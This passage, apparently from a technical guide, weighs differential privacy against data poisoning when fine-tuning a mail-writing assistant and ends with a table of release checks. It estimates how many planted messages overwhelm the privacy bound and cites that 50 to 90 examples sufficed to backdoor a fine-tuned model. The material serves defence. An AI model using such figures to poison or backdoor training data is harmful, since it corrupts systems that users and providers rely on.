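Differential privacy restricts a poisoned record in the same way as a private one. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, imagine the attacker changing the training set one record at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so after k changes

Pr[attack succeeds with k poisoned records] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[same result without poison]

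again ignoring δ. Suppose clean training would produce an assistant with some harmful behaviour once in a million runs. With ε = 0.1, 50 planted messages can raise that to at most 0.015%, and 100 messages to 2.2%. At 139 messages the bound passes 100% and no longer limits anything. With ε = 2, this takes only seven.

In fine-tuning experiments without differential privacy, 50 to 90 examples were enough to plant a backdoor. To rule out such an attack by proof alone, the provider would need an ε near 0.1. Chua and colleagues already measured a perplexity of 35 at an ε of 0.5, which is a weaker guarantee. If the guarantee covers whole accounts, all the messages from one account count as a single record, but an attacker can open more accounts. Differential privacy's limit on the attacker's influence weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records, whereas partition aggregation guarantees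 that up to a fixed number of insertions can't change the result of a vote.

Real attacks may need more poisoned data than the formula suggests. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit, though they tested private learners that were simpler than a language model.

### Choosing for the writing assistant

The provider wants its assistant to learn how customers write without learning facts about them, which makes private fine-tuning more attractive than it would be for a system that has to answer questions. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues on recent AI topics, 31.6% of a model's claims were correct after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy. The provider should therefore check whether private training makes the assistant invent dates and telephone numbers in its drafts.

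Software is no longer much of an obstacle to private fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, the open-source library Google used for VaultGemma, as a tool for companies that fine-tune models on their own data. However, private fine-tuning protects only the data used in fine-tuning, such as customers' mail, and not any personal data from the web that an ordinary downloaded model may already have memorised.

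| Situation | Choice | What can still leak | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail from clinics, law firms and customers who refused consent | Leave it out of training | Copies quoted in other customers' mail; mail the assistant reads while drafting | Search the training set for the excluded addresses |
| Passwords, account numbers and diagnoses in the remaining mail | Mask them | Formats the detector misses; identifying context | Attack the model before and after fine-tuning and compare |
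| Signatures, quoted threads and circulars | Deduplicate by paragraph | The copy that remains; reworded copies | Plant canaries as often as the most repeated text that remains |
| All other customers' mail | Fine-tune privately with each customer as the unit, starting at ε = 2 | Facts that many customers mention | Run membership tests; judge drafts in each language |
| Drafts too poor at that ε | Fine-tune on letters that staff write for the purpose | Anything staff copy from real mail | Compare the letters with customers' mail |
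| Personal data from the web in the downloaded model | Filter answers; consider VaultGemma if weaker drafts are acceptable | Reworded answers; widely repeated facts | Try repeated and reworded requests for known contact details |
| A customer asks for deletion after training | Retrain from the downloaded model without that customer's mail | Older versions still in use | Confirm that the provider has withdrawn every older version |
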